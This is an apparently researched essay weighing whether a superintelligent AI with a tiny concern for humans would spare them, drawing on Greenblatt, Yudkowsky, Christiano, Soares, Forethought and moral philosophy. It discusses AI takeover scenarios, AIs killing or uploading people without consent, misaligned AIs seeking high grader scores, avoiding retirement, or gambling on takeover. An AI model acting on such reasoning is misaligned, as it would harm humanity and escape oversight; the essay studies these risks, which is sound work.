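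The commenter thought that concern measured as a share described people well, along with minds made of many negotiating parts, but was a poor description of AIs that companies produce by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. A blunter reply accused Greenblatt of building a human failing, insensitivity to scale, into a superintelligence. On this view, humans may happen to care this way, but an advanced mind is especially unlikely to, because ignoring scale in general would cripple many of its other abilities. Greenblatt thought it far from obvious that advanced minds would care only about how matter ends up arranged, in proportion to how much of it there is.

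The accusation confuses share-based concern with ignoring scale. Someone who pays as much to save one lake as to save a hundred is ignoring scale, and a mind that did so everywhere would plan badly. An agent with share-based concern can know exactly how many galaxies it is giving up. It gives up more for the same people when it is richer, as a millionaire pays more for the same seat on a plane. The logarithmic AI and the AI that dislikes a tainted project both have coherent preferences, so competence neither rules out share-based concern nor makes it more likely. This does not answer the commenter's doubt about how training shapes an AI.

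This would be hard to settle from an AI's present behaviour. Suppose a system with a budget of $100 regularly gives up $1 to avoid harming somebody. It might be following a rule of giving up 1% of its budget, or it might value the person at $1 whatever its budget. Both would lead to the same behaviour until the budget changed, so an experimenter would have to vary the system's wealth over a wide range to tell them apart. Even then, a result found with thousands of dollars would need to hold when the system controlled billions of galaxies.

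Greenblatt later became less confident, and in the comments he raised his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%. His notes had given around 25% for a high fraction of people dying that way. He also put at about 35% the chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, the same share as in the galaxy example. The commenter he was answering thought the second estimate seemed high but not crazy.

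### Competing small concerns

That commenter had raised a different difficulty. Even an AI that does give away small fractions of its wealth might care about humanity no more than about an almost endless list of other things. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he says that Arnault would run out of money before buying three billion things at $77 each.

In the galaxy example, if the AI divided everything equally among ten billion concerns, each would get one galaxy, which is just enough to spare humanity. With a hundred billion concerns, each would get a tenth of a galaxy, which is too little. This can't happen if each concern has a weight of one in a billion, because at most a billion such concerns can share the AI's resources. A long list of concerns is therefore a reason to doubt that humanity's weight is as high as one in a billion, but if it is that high, the length of the list doesn't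 matter.

The commenter also described an AI that doesn't set aside shares of its resources. For each block of resources, it looks for the best use, and humanity is always a candidate but never the best one. This could happen even if the AI considered only the Solar System, because it may prefer to use the Solar System for something else. The commenter argued that it would be strange to be confident that an AI would set aside a share for people when these alternatives seem no less likely. Sparing people would take few resources, so it's worth hoping that an AI cares a little, but that doesn't make it more likely than not that its caring is organised in a way that would lead it to spare them.

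An AI that cares slightly about keeping humans alive can more easily accommodate competing wishes about other galaxies than competing wishes about Earth itself. The commenter who brought up the peaches listed a few wishes of the second kind. An AI with many faint wishes might want to fill the planet with intelligent life, make it beautiful, save its ecosystem or have everyone on it obey the law, in some form that kills the people who live there. If a weak wish can lead an AI to save people, another can lead it to kill them, and having resources elsewhere does not settle which wish prevails on Earth. Greenblatt replied that keeping humans alive would take few resources, even if the AI did something else that destroyed the planet. That works if the AI's other wish concerns the land or the oceans, since it can move the people first, but not if the wish is about the people.

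Concern for other creatures could also increase what an AI must give up to avoid harm. One commenter observed that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans. It would then have to protect whole ecosystems, which is harder than putting eight billion people in shelters. In the model, such an AI has a larger *k* because it has more to protect, but *c* might grow faster.

All these conditions also assume that the agent notices tiny differences and acts on them. If the AI gives others a weight of one in a billion and restraint requires a sacrifice of one part in ten billion, it comes out ahead by 9 parts in 10¹⁰, and a slightly larger error anywhere in its calculation would cancel that gain. Greenblatt admits that people and organisations almost never do well at fulfilling extremely small priorities that are easy to satisfy but unrelated to their other work, though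 he thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better placed to. Levin is more doubtful that AIs will make such calculations at all. He says that when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a deluded or consciously malicious persona, and he expects a significant share of future failures to look like that.

### Do saturating preferences last?

If an AI's wants could be fully satisfied, most of these problems would be settled in humanity's favour, since an AI with all the galaxies it wants has no good use for another. Some of the motives that training instils by accident may be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from whatever grades its work, which the developers could simply give it. The author sees various signs of such motives in existing models,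 some of which may also want to avoid retirement or to keep a public voice through a blog.

However, it is difficult to determine a model's preferences. The author offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 charity donations as a reward for cooperating, and it mostly responded that it had no preferences of its own. In one of two trials, it suggested that it would prefer a donation, but only because that seemed the right thing to do.

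The main concern in the essay is AIs with mixed motives. Suppose 90% of an AI's drive is for something easy to provide and 10% is for something ambitious. Once the developers have provided the first, the ambitious 10% determines nearly everything the AI does, apart from its remaining fear of being caught and losing what it has. Redwood Research therefore recommends the policy mainly where motives that are easy to satisfy are the main way an AI departs from its developers' intentions.

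In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that a preference about the whole world is simpler than one limited in space, time and effort, so training is more likely to produce the unlimited kind. If an AI has a hundred separate wants, at least one of them probably has no limit, and that one would give it enough reason to enclose the Sun.

Such an AI could still spare people. Suppose its limited wants, all of them met, are worth 1 in total, its one unlimited want adds a small amount *a* for every galaxy, and sparing people means giving up one galaxy. If it values people at a billionth, it spares them as long as *a* is no more than a billionth. With *a* at a billionth, ten billion galaxies would bring it a total of 10 from the unlimited want, ten times as much as from all its other wants together, and it would still give up one galaxy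 to spare people. Yudkowsky's argument gives a strong reason to expect an AI that never has enough, but how much it would mind losing one galaxy also depends on the strength of the unlimited want.

He also argues that limited ambition may not last. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any outcome it considers good enough. It has no objection to building a maximiser, an agent that always wants more, because a maximiser will also deliver a good enough outcome. Similarly, a very lazy person who could create tireless genies might do so because it would take the least effort. In the galaxy example, an AI that needed a thousand galaxies might build a successor that took all ten billion, and the successor would have its own reasons to use Earth.

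A slight concern for people could protect them if the AI used it to choose between successors. If two designs would each secure a thousand galaxies, the AI would build the one that left people alone. But an AI that settles for the first acceptable design it finds would never compare the two. Whether the concern has any effect therefore depends on whether the agent keeps looking after it finds an acceptable design, which the condition for restraint doesn't include.

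Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that companies train AIs to value resources according to a formula that approaches 1 as resources increase, mainly so that misaligned AIs will accept modest pay rather than gamble on a takeover. With the formula's α set at 0.01 per dollar, an AI would take a 51% chance of about $394 over a 50% chance of the whole universe. Forethought argues that a clever AI would not reason its way out of this seemingly foolish choice, because its preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice. Nobody could exploit the AI through a series of trades that each look good but together leave it worse off. If it would turn down a gamble once, it would still do so when it expected to face the same gamble many times, unlike agents with some other kinds of risk aversion.

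If that is right, Yudkowsky's argument about successors is weaker against these agents than against satisficers. A maximiser with linear preferences would take the 50% chance of getting the universe, which its cautious maker considers the worse option, so the maker has a reason to build a successor as cautious as itself. That reason weakens if the successor is certain to win, because then it takes no risk that its maker would mind.

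Caution about resources also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid harming others. Forethought acknowledges that an overly risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than take a fair chance of being paid $394. An AI that cared only about human welfare, and was risk-averse about it, might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. The added risk *p* can matter far more to such an agent than the galaxy.

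It is unclear whether companies could instil these preferences. They would train the AI largely on small gambles, such as a choice between a certain $4 and an even chance of $10, and the training would have to carry over to a choice about seizing the world. Forethought suggests training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. It reports that in early experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. The high-stakes choices were hypothetical, since nobody can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over. Forethought also concedes that the rest of an AI's training may make it more ambitious.

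A mind that begins with several balanced motives might not keep them balanced. One of Greenblatt's commenters gave about a 50% chance that AIs would end up maximising whichever motive was strongest. The commenter suggested that a mind under pressure to make its goals stable might let one goal take over completely. A concern for others with only a billionth of the total weight would be among the first motives to disappear.

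An agent's parts might also make a deal that favours the kind part. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai recalls an argument about people who want as much total well-being as possible. Before learning how large the universe is, they should have agreed to give up influence if it turned out to be small in exchange for more influence if it turned out to be vast, since there is far more to gain in a vast universe. Perhaps they should now act as if they had made that deal.

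The same trade can help when a stake is too small to spare humanity. Suppose an AI doesn't yet know whether it can reach ten billion galaxies or a hundred trillion, and thinks the two equally likely. Its kind part holds a stake of one in a hundred billion, which is a tenth of a galaxy in the small universe and a thousand galaxies in the large one. Sparing humanity takes one galaxy in either universe. The kind part can offer 900 galaxies in the large universe in exchange for nine-tenths of a galaxy in the small one. A part that only wants as many galaxies as possible should readily accept, and humanity would then survive in both universes.

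The arithmetic assumes that sparing people takes one galaxy in either universe. If the number of galaxies lost rises in proportion to the total, as it does when the loss comes from delay, sparing humanity in the large universe takes 10,000 galaxies, and the kind part has nothing to spare for a trade. An AI that already knows the size of the universe when its parts start to bargain also has no uncertainty left to trade on, and the part that wants galaxies would have to honour a deal it never made. Dai says that people who want to maximise total well-being may not accept his argument.

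## What must the concern be about to protect anyone?

An AI could devote a billionth of its resources to humanity and still leave nobody alive. It might use that share for a museum of human culture, or for a new and better-looking species of human, and kill the people alive today to make room. So people's safety depends on what the AI cares about as well as on how much it will give up.

Christiano used cows as an example in a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). If people only liked how cows look, they could replace the cows with cow-shaped objects that look even better. He thinks people also care a little about the actual cows getting what they want. He called this kindness, meaning concern for whatever weak agents happen to exist. Several other kinds of concern resemble kindness but would do much less to protect a population in the agent's way.

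The butterfly collector cares about how beautiful or interesting the butterflies are. An AI that found people fascinating would keep enough of them to look at, and might prefer them frozen, because a living society keeps changing. It might not need real people. A commenter on the notes by Greenblatt of Redwood Research observed that a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet.

An AI that cared only about humanity's survival, and not about individual people, could treat us as some conservationists treat deer, culling individuals while protecting the species. It could even store the human genome and a copy of the internet, let everyone die, and make new humans once its expansion was well under way.

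Concern for welfare rules out torture but is fully compatible with painless extinction. One of Christiano's critics in the 2023 discussion loathes factory farming and would spend a large fraction of their own resources to end it. They also like chickens and wish them well, yet "would not bat an eyelid" at a future without any. An AI that also wanted happiness to exist could produce it without continuing anyone's life. A respondent in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a later thread that reprints much of the discussion, imagined an AI that copies everyone's momentary state of mind and fills the universe with copies frozen in bliss.

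### Wishes, babies and fish

The remaining possibility is that the AI cares about what people themselves want, but Soares doubted that even this would keep them safe. He called Christiano's notion of kindness "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word had too many other associations. He thought the idea was so loosely defined that an AI could be pseudokind in many ways, most of which would end badly for the people it cares about.

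If an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on granting people's wishes, Soares imagines that only the most careful and conscientious people would manage to use their wishes in ways that left them alive and well. Many teenagers, he says, have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if given the power. A baby wants milk and warmth and has never asked to grow up, so an AI that set out to satisfy the baby's preferences might not let it age.

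The obvious repair is for the AI to follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls their extrapolated volition. Such an AI would presumably let the baby grow up. But it would have to decide whose reflection counts and how they should reflect. The respondent who imagined the frozen bliss listed several things that "a human's values" could mean, including momentary urges, the goals a person would state if asked at once, the goals they would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with friends, and the outcome of long reflection, which could itself go in many ways. Soares accepts that a superintelligence could work out which meaning people would endorse, but he doubts that it would care about that one rather than another.

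An AI that cares about what people would want on reflection could also override what they want now. If it was sure that people would eventually be glad to leave their bodies behind, it could clear the planet over their protests and believe it was serving them.

Soares also denied that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want. But if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that ended with them rising to a higher form of life and learning the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. He guessed that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it friendship too, rather than simply grant its desires. More generally, he worried that an agent with a tiny budget for one thing will spend it on something similar that it likes better.

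Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes considering what the creatures being helped want. If they hate the proposed help, normal people try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, might help humanity in a way that most humans consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual.

Christiano asked Soares to picture a weaker species that can speak clearly, waiting for humans to arrive. One creature hopes that the humans, who gain nothing by killing its species, will let it carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is certain that the humans will transform their society into something as bad as death. Christiano thought the second creature was wrong about humans. He said that attempts to respect someone's preferences usually involve autonomy and self-determination, which are much simpler ideas than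 extrapolated volition, or what someone would want after ideal reflection. Humans can avoid killing a species without working out its extrapolated volition.

Soares answered that he had a more gradual change in mind, in which the creatures might endorse every step and still end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. For example, a man might ask an AI to take away his grief, then his boredom, then his need for other people, until he had little in common with the person who made the first request.

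Consultation offers no protection against that. It does protect against sudden death or forced removal, because people would object at once, and those are the harms that an AI's industrial expansion threatens. The fish and the baby are poor guides to these cases because neither can say no. Soares moved partway toward this view. He had guessed that an AI's version of caring would most likely leave people dead, though he wasn't sure he was more than 90% confident. By the end he gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in some way it preferred.

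### Leaving others alone

Another participant suggested that an agent afraid of ruining some aliens by granting their wishes could simply give them no new power or wisdom, and at worst they would carry on as before. Vladimir Nesov proposed strict non-intervention as a first approximation to kindness. Because any contact with the outside could corrupt people, the agent would seal them off together with their surroundings, give them some computing power and let them run indefinitely. He added that people in a sealed world could still ruin it, as humanity might by building dangerous AI.

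This answers the problem of wishes well, since an agent can always decline to grant one. It is less complete when the weak party is in the way, because leaving people alone on an intact Earth takes more resources than any other way of sparing them, and the AI would still have to police them. The AI would probably offer at most a guarded planet whose inhabitants run their own affairs but cannot expand. Soares describes even the happiest future that slight concern might bring as "small, limited, ultimately-childless". But people would be alive in that future, which is all that restraint guarantees.

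### Existing minds and better ones

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, raised a different objection. He doubted that concern for existing minds would survive reflection. He expected that reflecting on his own values would probably lead him to stop giving special consideration to those alive in 2022 and extend it to all possible minds, some of which would seem to him more worth having. An AI might likewise direct its kindness at an idealised human. He speculated that for a language model this might be a mind even better than people at producing internet text.

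Such an AI could be worse for the people alive now than an indifferent one. They use matter that could support a great many of the minds it prefers, so its concern for those minds gives it a further reason to remove them. Strengthening that concern would make restraint less likely, though stronger concern usually has the opposite effect.

Christiano thought Habryka was describing a kind of impartiality that is common among utilitarians and very rare elsewhere. Habryka disagreed, and gave the analogy of a person from a pre-modern society complaining that future humans will do nothing for the gods in the sky. Modern people do nothing for the gods because they no longer think the word refers to anything that needs their help, not because they decided to be harsh. A superintelligence might likewise conclude that "existing", "weak" and "preferences" don't refer to anything that needs its help.

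The comparison is weaker than it looks. People stopped sacrificing to gods because they stopped believing the gods existed. A superintelligence that studied humans would find eight billion creatures who avoid death and say they want to live. It might conclude that "preference" is a crude word for what goes on in them, but it could still observe just as easily that they object to being killed.

Greenblatt thought Habryka was implying that humans, after enough reflection, would choose human extinction and use the resources for something else, which he found implausible. He could imagine that, on reflection, he would want to end any copies of himself to make room for something better, and he would accept that. But he expected that he would still keep alive the people who wanted to live. In his view, an existing person's wish to go on living gives them a claim that a merely possible person lacks,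 since nobody is wronged if an AI never makes the better mind.

Humans already make this kind of exception for particular individuals. The respondent with the list of values noted that people who love dogs may still want to make them prettier or more obedient, and that someone who loves their country might rewrite its culture beyond recognition if they could. Most people would not take their friends apart and reassemble them more attractively, even with godlike power. The respondent expected AIs to care about humanity as people care about animals and cultures, and not as they care about friends. (Whether an AI would care in any of these ways is a further matter.)

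Another participant argued that an AI with even slight kindness would stay recognisably kind as it developed, because it would foresee a horrifying result and stop. Habryka replied that the result might not horrify the AI. He knows people who became utilitarians through a process that they endorse but he finds appalling. An AI could therefore protect its kindness carefully and still end up with a version of it that excludes us.

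### Aliens on a useful planet

Greenblatt tested the objection by reversing the roles. Suppose humans keep control of the future and come across aliens whose planet would make excellent computing material, but the aliens want to go on living there. He asked whether humans would do something to the aliens that the aliens consider as bad as being killed. He thought it reasonably likely that humans would instead respect the actual preferences of existing intelligent beings.

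One commenter thought humans would upload the aliens regardless of what the aliens said, because the same matter could then run vastly more aliens and humans. In the commenter's view, humans would care about the aliens' preferences but rank them below their own.

Another commenter imagined a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality holds that the best possible future is to build a superintelligence that makes paperclips, then die and become paperclips themselves, along with their children. The children would have other interests if raised differently. The adults would strongly object to any interference and would not accept a large supply of paperclips elsewhere as compensation. The commenter predicted that a significant faction of humanity would demand violent intervention, and concluded that humans do not respect weaker agents' preferences in a way that keeps those agents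 safe.

That case differs from Greenblatt's because its aliens are about to kill their own children and build a machine that might endanger everyone else. Someone who would intervene for those reasons might still refuse to interfere with a peaceful planet to get its minerals. Soares's young aliens belong somewhere in between. Teaching them friendship is harmless if they can leave the lesson, but no longer harmless if humans rewire them until they enjoy it.

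The commenters were reporting intuitions, so none of this is evidence about what a human civilisation with such power would do. At least one commenter intended to upload the aliens. But the humans in these examples mostly threaten the aliens because they want to improve or rescue them, and hardly ever because they want the single planet they would gain.

### Copying people without asking

Uploading matters because a slightly concerned AI may find it the most convenient way to preserve people. In the example with ten billion galaxies, leaving people alone on Earth loses the AI one galaxy, while uploading everyone loses it a hundredth of a galaxy, using Greenblatt's figure of a trillionth of the total. Suppose the AI values leaving people alone at ten galaxies and uploading them 95% as much. Leaving them alone is then worth a net 9 galaxies to it and uploading them 9.49, so it uploads everybody.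 An AI with the same level of concern would leave people alone if it thought an unwanted upload was at least a tenth worse than no upload. To think that, it would have to give some weight to the missing consent, but it wouldn't have to regard copying as murder.

Greenblatt thinks the AI may lose less than this by choosing shelters over brain scans. The main loss in either case is the delay while the AI rounds people up, and he expects that moving them into shelters would take about as long as scanning their brains. If so, an AI with even a faint respect for consent would favour the shelters. He thinks it is a natural principle to upload people who consider it death only if there is no better option.

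It is harder to say whether uploading someone wrongs them if they would later approve of it. Greenblatt doesn't count such an upload as a death, but he calls the matter messy. One of his commenters could imagine an AI reasonably claiming to know better than you what you will want after a month of thinking about it.

Later approval is weak evidence when the AI controls everything that happens to the person in the meantime. Greenblatt rules out the crudest way of getting it, since he would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains to approve of it. But an AI that runs your mind and builds your surroundings has many gentler ways to get your approval. Also, Soares says that most people he meets are sceptical that an upload would be them, and if they are right, the approval comes from someone else.

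Doctors sometimes operate on unconscious patients, expecting them to be grateful later, because the patients cannot answer and waiting would be dangerous. An AI that can scan eight billion brains can also ask eight billion people whether they want to be uploaded, and its reason for hurrying is its own expansion. If it expects them to approve, that is a good reason to offer uploading and explain it well, but not to upload people who refuse.

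Asking is not a complete safeguard either. The same commenter imagined an AI that manoeuvres people into a choice between dying, living at a modest standard, and uploading to a life a thousand times richer. Most people might choose the upload after reflection, but the commenter called this ambiguous consent at best, since the AI set the terms. Some would still refuse. Another commenter bet that a significant part of the population, including many religious people, fears uploading and sale to an alien zoo more than death.

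### A rule or a wish to improve

An AI that wants to do well by humanity has to choose among all the things it could do with people. Suppose it has a thousand options that take few resources, such as leaving people as they are, uploading them, making them wiser, or replacing them with happier successors. People survive unchanged only if the AI rates leaving them as they are above the other 999 options. Devoting more resources to humanity doesn't help them, because the AI could also use those resources for the alternatives.

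A fixed rule against harming people keeps them out of this contest, because it never allows the AI to kill them or alter them against their will. The AI may think there are better uses for a planet than supporting present-day humans and still leave them there. The rule has to specify what counts as harm, and an AI might interpret it in a way that people would reject. But the rule doesn't require a correct theory of what is good for them. If it gives people a veto, the AI can settle many doubtful cases by asking them, and they can still accept any improvement they want.

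The respondent who wrote about dogs and friends doubted that such rules would be enough, because an AI that had to act nicely but had no nice goals would look for a way to reach a world without humans while never being mean. People have wiped out animals without cruelty, as a side effect of other activities. A rule that forbids only deliberate killing would permit this, so the rule also has to cover side effects that the AI can foresee.

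Even then, the AI could look for outcomes that its concern didn't rule out. It might make life so entertaining that people stopped having children, then take over the planet after the last person died of old age. Many people would call that a catastrophe, because humanity would have lost its future. But everyone alive at the start would have lived out their lives, whereas an AI that wanted to improve humanity might have replaced them all in the first year.

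## How do different moral outlooks treat a cheap sacrifice?

Suppose that the agent with ten billion galaxies wants to devote them all to whatever it thinks best, but eight billion people live in one of them, which it can use only by killing them. Whether it ought to hold back depends on which moral outlook is right, and on several of them the tiny share has no bearing on the answer. (Agents that want people to suffer, out of spite or as punishment, are a separate case.)

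### Adding up well-being

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of well-being in it, whoever enjoys it. Let *v* be the well-being the agent could create in one galaxy, and *h* the well-being that the people and their descendants would have there if it left them alone. Using every galaxy produces 10¹⁰*v*, and sparing the people produces (10¹⁰ − 1)*v* + *h*. The difference is

*v* − *h*,

because the other galaxies cancel out. The agent should spare the people only if they would get at least as much well-being out of their galaxy as it could, and they almost certainly would not. Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, describes an AI that fills the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. To save resources, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't need.

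In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered building an AI that would work out what is morally right and then do it. He warned that if the right thing were to maximise pleasure minus suffering, the AI might turn the whole accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested keeping back "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", where humans and animals could build civilisations that might last for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still go to pleasure. He was inclined to prefer this option. He admitted that anyone who chooses it is not putting moral duty above everything else, but he thought such a person could still place great weight on morality.

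Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagreed. He imagines Bostrom writing the last bit of the AI's program and choosing the preserve. That choice affects only the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere has no bearing on whether it was right. Haggstrom supposes that the preserve would hold 10²⁴ thriving beings, while the same galaxy could have held 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. For each being in the preserve, a billion trillion others would never exist. By utilitarian standards, choosing the preserve would be far worse than anything anyone has ever done. He compares the argument from fractions to excusing a murder on the ground that seven billion other people are still alive.

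For a total utilitarian, Haggstrom is right, since only *v* and *h* matter. His comparison with murder is less convincing. Murder is wrong, however many people survive it, because it takes somebody's life. In Bostrom's example, only the people living in the Milky Way could lose their lives, and they do if there is no preserve. The preserve would only prevent the 10⁴⁵ happier beings from coming into existence. The comparison therefore works against the preserve only for someone who thinks that failing to create a happy being is about as bad as killing one.

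Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and denies only that this preference is consistent with placing great weight on morality. Whether it is consistent depends on how we measure weight. Someone who keeps one galaxy in a hundred billion gives up nearly everything for morality, but also puts their own kind ahead of 10⁴⁵ happier lives.

Doubts about whether hedonium would feel anything would hardly ever change a utilitarian's mind. On Haggstrom's numbers, the agent should still use the galaxy for hedonium unless the chance of success was below one in 10²¹. Danger to the other galaxies is a better reason to hold back. A utilitarian would leave the people alone if attacking them added more than a one in ten billion chance of losing all those galaxies.

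The verdict also changes if only existing people count. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On that view, only existing people have a claim to the galaxy. But they point out that a strict version would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people reject it. A milder version gives existing people extra weight. For today's eight billion people to outweigh the possible people in Haggstrom's calculation, each would have to count for about 10³⁵ possible people.

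### Preventing suffering

People with suffering-focused views think preventing suffering is more important than creating happiness. The strictest give happiness no weight, so in their view the agent sacrifices nothing by leaving the galaxy alone and forgoing 10⁴⁵ blissful minds.

An agent that gives priority to preventing suffering might still kill people when sparing them would require little sacrifice. Some of them and their descendants will suffer, and a painless death would prevent that, so the agent has a reason to kill them however little it would give up by sparing them. It would reach a different conclusion if the people found a way to live without suffering, or if it regarded death as bad in itself. Strict believers in this outlook would forbid torture even if avoiding it required almost any sacrifice.

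Someone who gives pleasure and suffering equal weight could reach the same conclusion. Haggstrom imagines an AI that discovers that every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure. The best possible total is then zero, and the AI can reach it only by killing everyone. Haggstrom thinks evolution may have deluded the many people who say they are mostly happy.

Other views of this kind are more favourable to restraint. Shulman and Bostrom describe people who see no duty to fill the future with happiness but do see a duty to keep its total well-being above zero. Happy minds can then make up for miserable ones. With 9,999,999,999 happy galaxies, the total is far above zero, so the agent doesn't need the last galaxy and could leave the people alone even if they were going to be unhappy.

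### Rights

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people have rights which nobody may violate for a greater good. Someone who sits through a painful hour at the dentist's gets the healthy teeth, but when a society sacrifices one person for the rest, the benefit goes to others. Nozick objected that utilitarians add up these losses and benefits as if they belonged to a single large person, when there are "only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives".

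Nozick concluded that rights are side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than a goal to promote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with someone who could stop three murders only by killing a fourth, innocent person. On Nozick's view, they must not do it. Likewise, the agent may not kill eight billion people to make room for 10⁴⁵ happy minds, even if those people occupied half of all the galaxies.

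Consent would change the verdict, and compensation might too. In one chapter, Nozick allows people to cross others' boundaries without permission if they fully compensate the people affected. An agent couldn't compensate people it killed, but if it had billions of galaxies, it could move people to a better planet and make them all far richer. Elsewhere in the book, Nozick insists that people have the right to decide what happens to them and their property, and on that reading the agent would need their permission.

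The people are also entitled to much less than Bostrom's preserve. Nozick's basic rights are rights against interference, not rights to help. Eight billion people have a right to their lives, but they can hardly claim a hundred billion stars that none of them has visited. An agent that respected their rights could probably take most of the galaxy and leave them one solar system.

Richard Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Because people lead separate lives, benefits to others may not fully make up for a harm, but that doesn't mean the benefits count for nothing. The Encyclopedia also objects that Nozick never explains why rights always override well-being, except perhaps where respecting them would lead to what he calls "catastrophic moral horror".

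Many philosophers who believe in such constraints accept an exception for averting a catastrophe. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast them with traditional Catholic moral theology, which holds that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. If the exception is allowed, whether it applies here depends on whether a galaxy without hedonium would be a catastrophe. It would be an enormous one if possible minds count as much as actual people. If they don't, it would harm nobody, and the exception wouldn't apply.

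### Agreement and self-interest

Contractualists ask which principles people could justify to one another. The eight billion people have an overwhelming objection to a principle that lets the agent kill them for their galaxy. The agent has only a weak objection to the opposite principle, which is that it would have slightly fewer galaxies. The size of the sacrifice does matter on this view, because the agent would have a serious objection too if sparing the people meant giving up nearly everything.

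The result could change if the parties to the agreement were different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, the economist John Harsanyi argued that people drawing up a social contract would choose utilitarianism. If they had to represent every mind that might ever exist, the people in the galaxy could easily lose again.

Some versions of contract theory base the terms of the contract on bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes perilously close to "might makes right". People who can neither resist nor offer anything would get nothing, even if they asked for very little. Such a theory would also give no guidance to a powerful agent that wanted to help them, because it covers only what the parties can extract from one another.

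A purely selfish agent whose limited wants are already met has no use for the people's galaxy, so they are safer with it than with a devoted utilitarian as long as they stay out of its way. But it also has no reason to protect them, and could harm them to avoid the smallest inconvenience.

### Easy rescue

Most people would think it monstrous to kill eight billion people for one more galaxy. They consider killing worse than failing to save someone, and they condemn even failing to save someone when it would be easy. The best-known example is from Singer (1972), *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even though your clothes will get muddy.

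Singer defends a strong principle, that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also defends a weaker one, which applies only when the thing is very bad and preventing it sacrifices nothing morally significant. He argues that neither the victim's distance from us nor the presence of other people who could help makes any difference. If we must get our clothes muddy to save a drowning stranger, we must surely do the same to avoid drowning one ourselves.

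However, Singer measures a sacrifice by its moral importance, not by its share of what you own. Muddying your clothes is trivial even if they are the only ones you have. He also says that failing to promote a comparable moral good counts as a sacrifice. A total utilitarian can therefore accept both principles and still take the galaxy, because 10⁴⁵ happy lives are at least as important as eight billion. Someone who gives no weight to minds that don't exist yet will weigh only the agent's ambition against those eight billion lives. The duty of easy rescue supports restraint only if giving up the galaxy is as morally trivial as muddying the clothes. If the agent needed the galaxy to save other people who were already dying, the common-sense answer would be less clear.

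The usual objection to Singer is that he demands too much, since there is always another child to save. He accepts that, with so much poverty in the world, we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, but he sees this as a criticism of our ordinary standards, not of his argument. Ord (2014) goes further in *Global poverty and the demands of morality*, arguing that every plausible moral theory must make strong demands of this kind.

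The objection is much weaker against a duty not to kill. If one galaxy in a million had people in it, the agent would have to leave 10,000 galaxies alone, only a millionth of the total. The duty would become burdensome only if a large share of the galaxies were inhabited, and then most people would say that the agent had no right to take them.

Singer also discusses why ordinary morality forbids theft but treats famine relief as optional. He cites the philosopher J. O. Urmson's suggestion that duties exist to prohibit behavior that would make living together intolerable. A society needs rules against killing and stealing among its members, but it can survive without helping outsiders. Singer thinks this may explain our attitudes but doesn't justify them. If the explanation is right, a society of powerful agents could have strict rules against killing one another and none that protect people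 outside it.

### A very unequal division

Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to leave humans 0.01% of everything applies to a world shared with super-beneficiaries, their name for minds that get far more well-being out of resources than any human can. Digital minds could qualify by, for example, needing fewer resources to live, thinking thousands of times faster, or feeling pleasures as intense as the worst human pain. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life and, if a month of life is equally good for a person and a digital mind, 120 times as much well-being.

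The paper compares this division with giving everything to either side. With that figure of 120, the three policies score roughly as follows.

| Policy | Total well-being, compared with the best policy | Value to humans, compared with having everything |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0.8% | 100% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0%, if humanity dies out |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | 90% or more |

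The division does well on both measures because total well-being rises in proportion to what the super-beneficiaries have, while humans gain less and less from each additional galaxy. With ten billion galaxies to divide, the humans' 0.01% would be a million galaxies, or one for every 8,000 people now alive.

Most of the other outlooks also favour the division over handing everything to one side, because nobody has to die for it and neither side could complain of being left with nothing. For people who care most about suffering, Shulman and Bostrom would add measures against the efficient mass production of misery, even if those measures left humans somewhat worse off.

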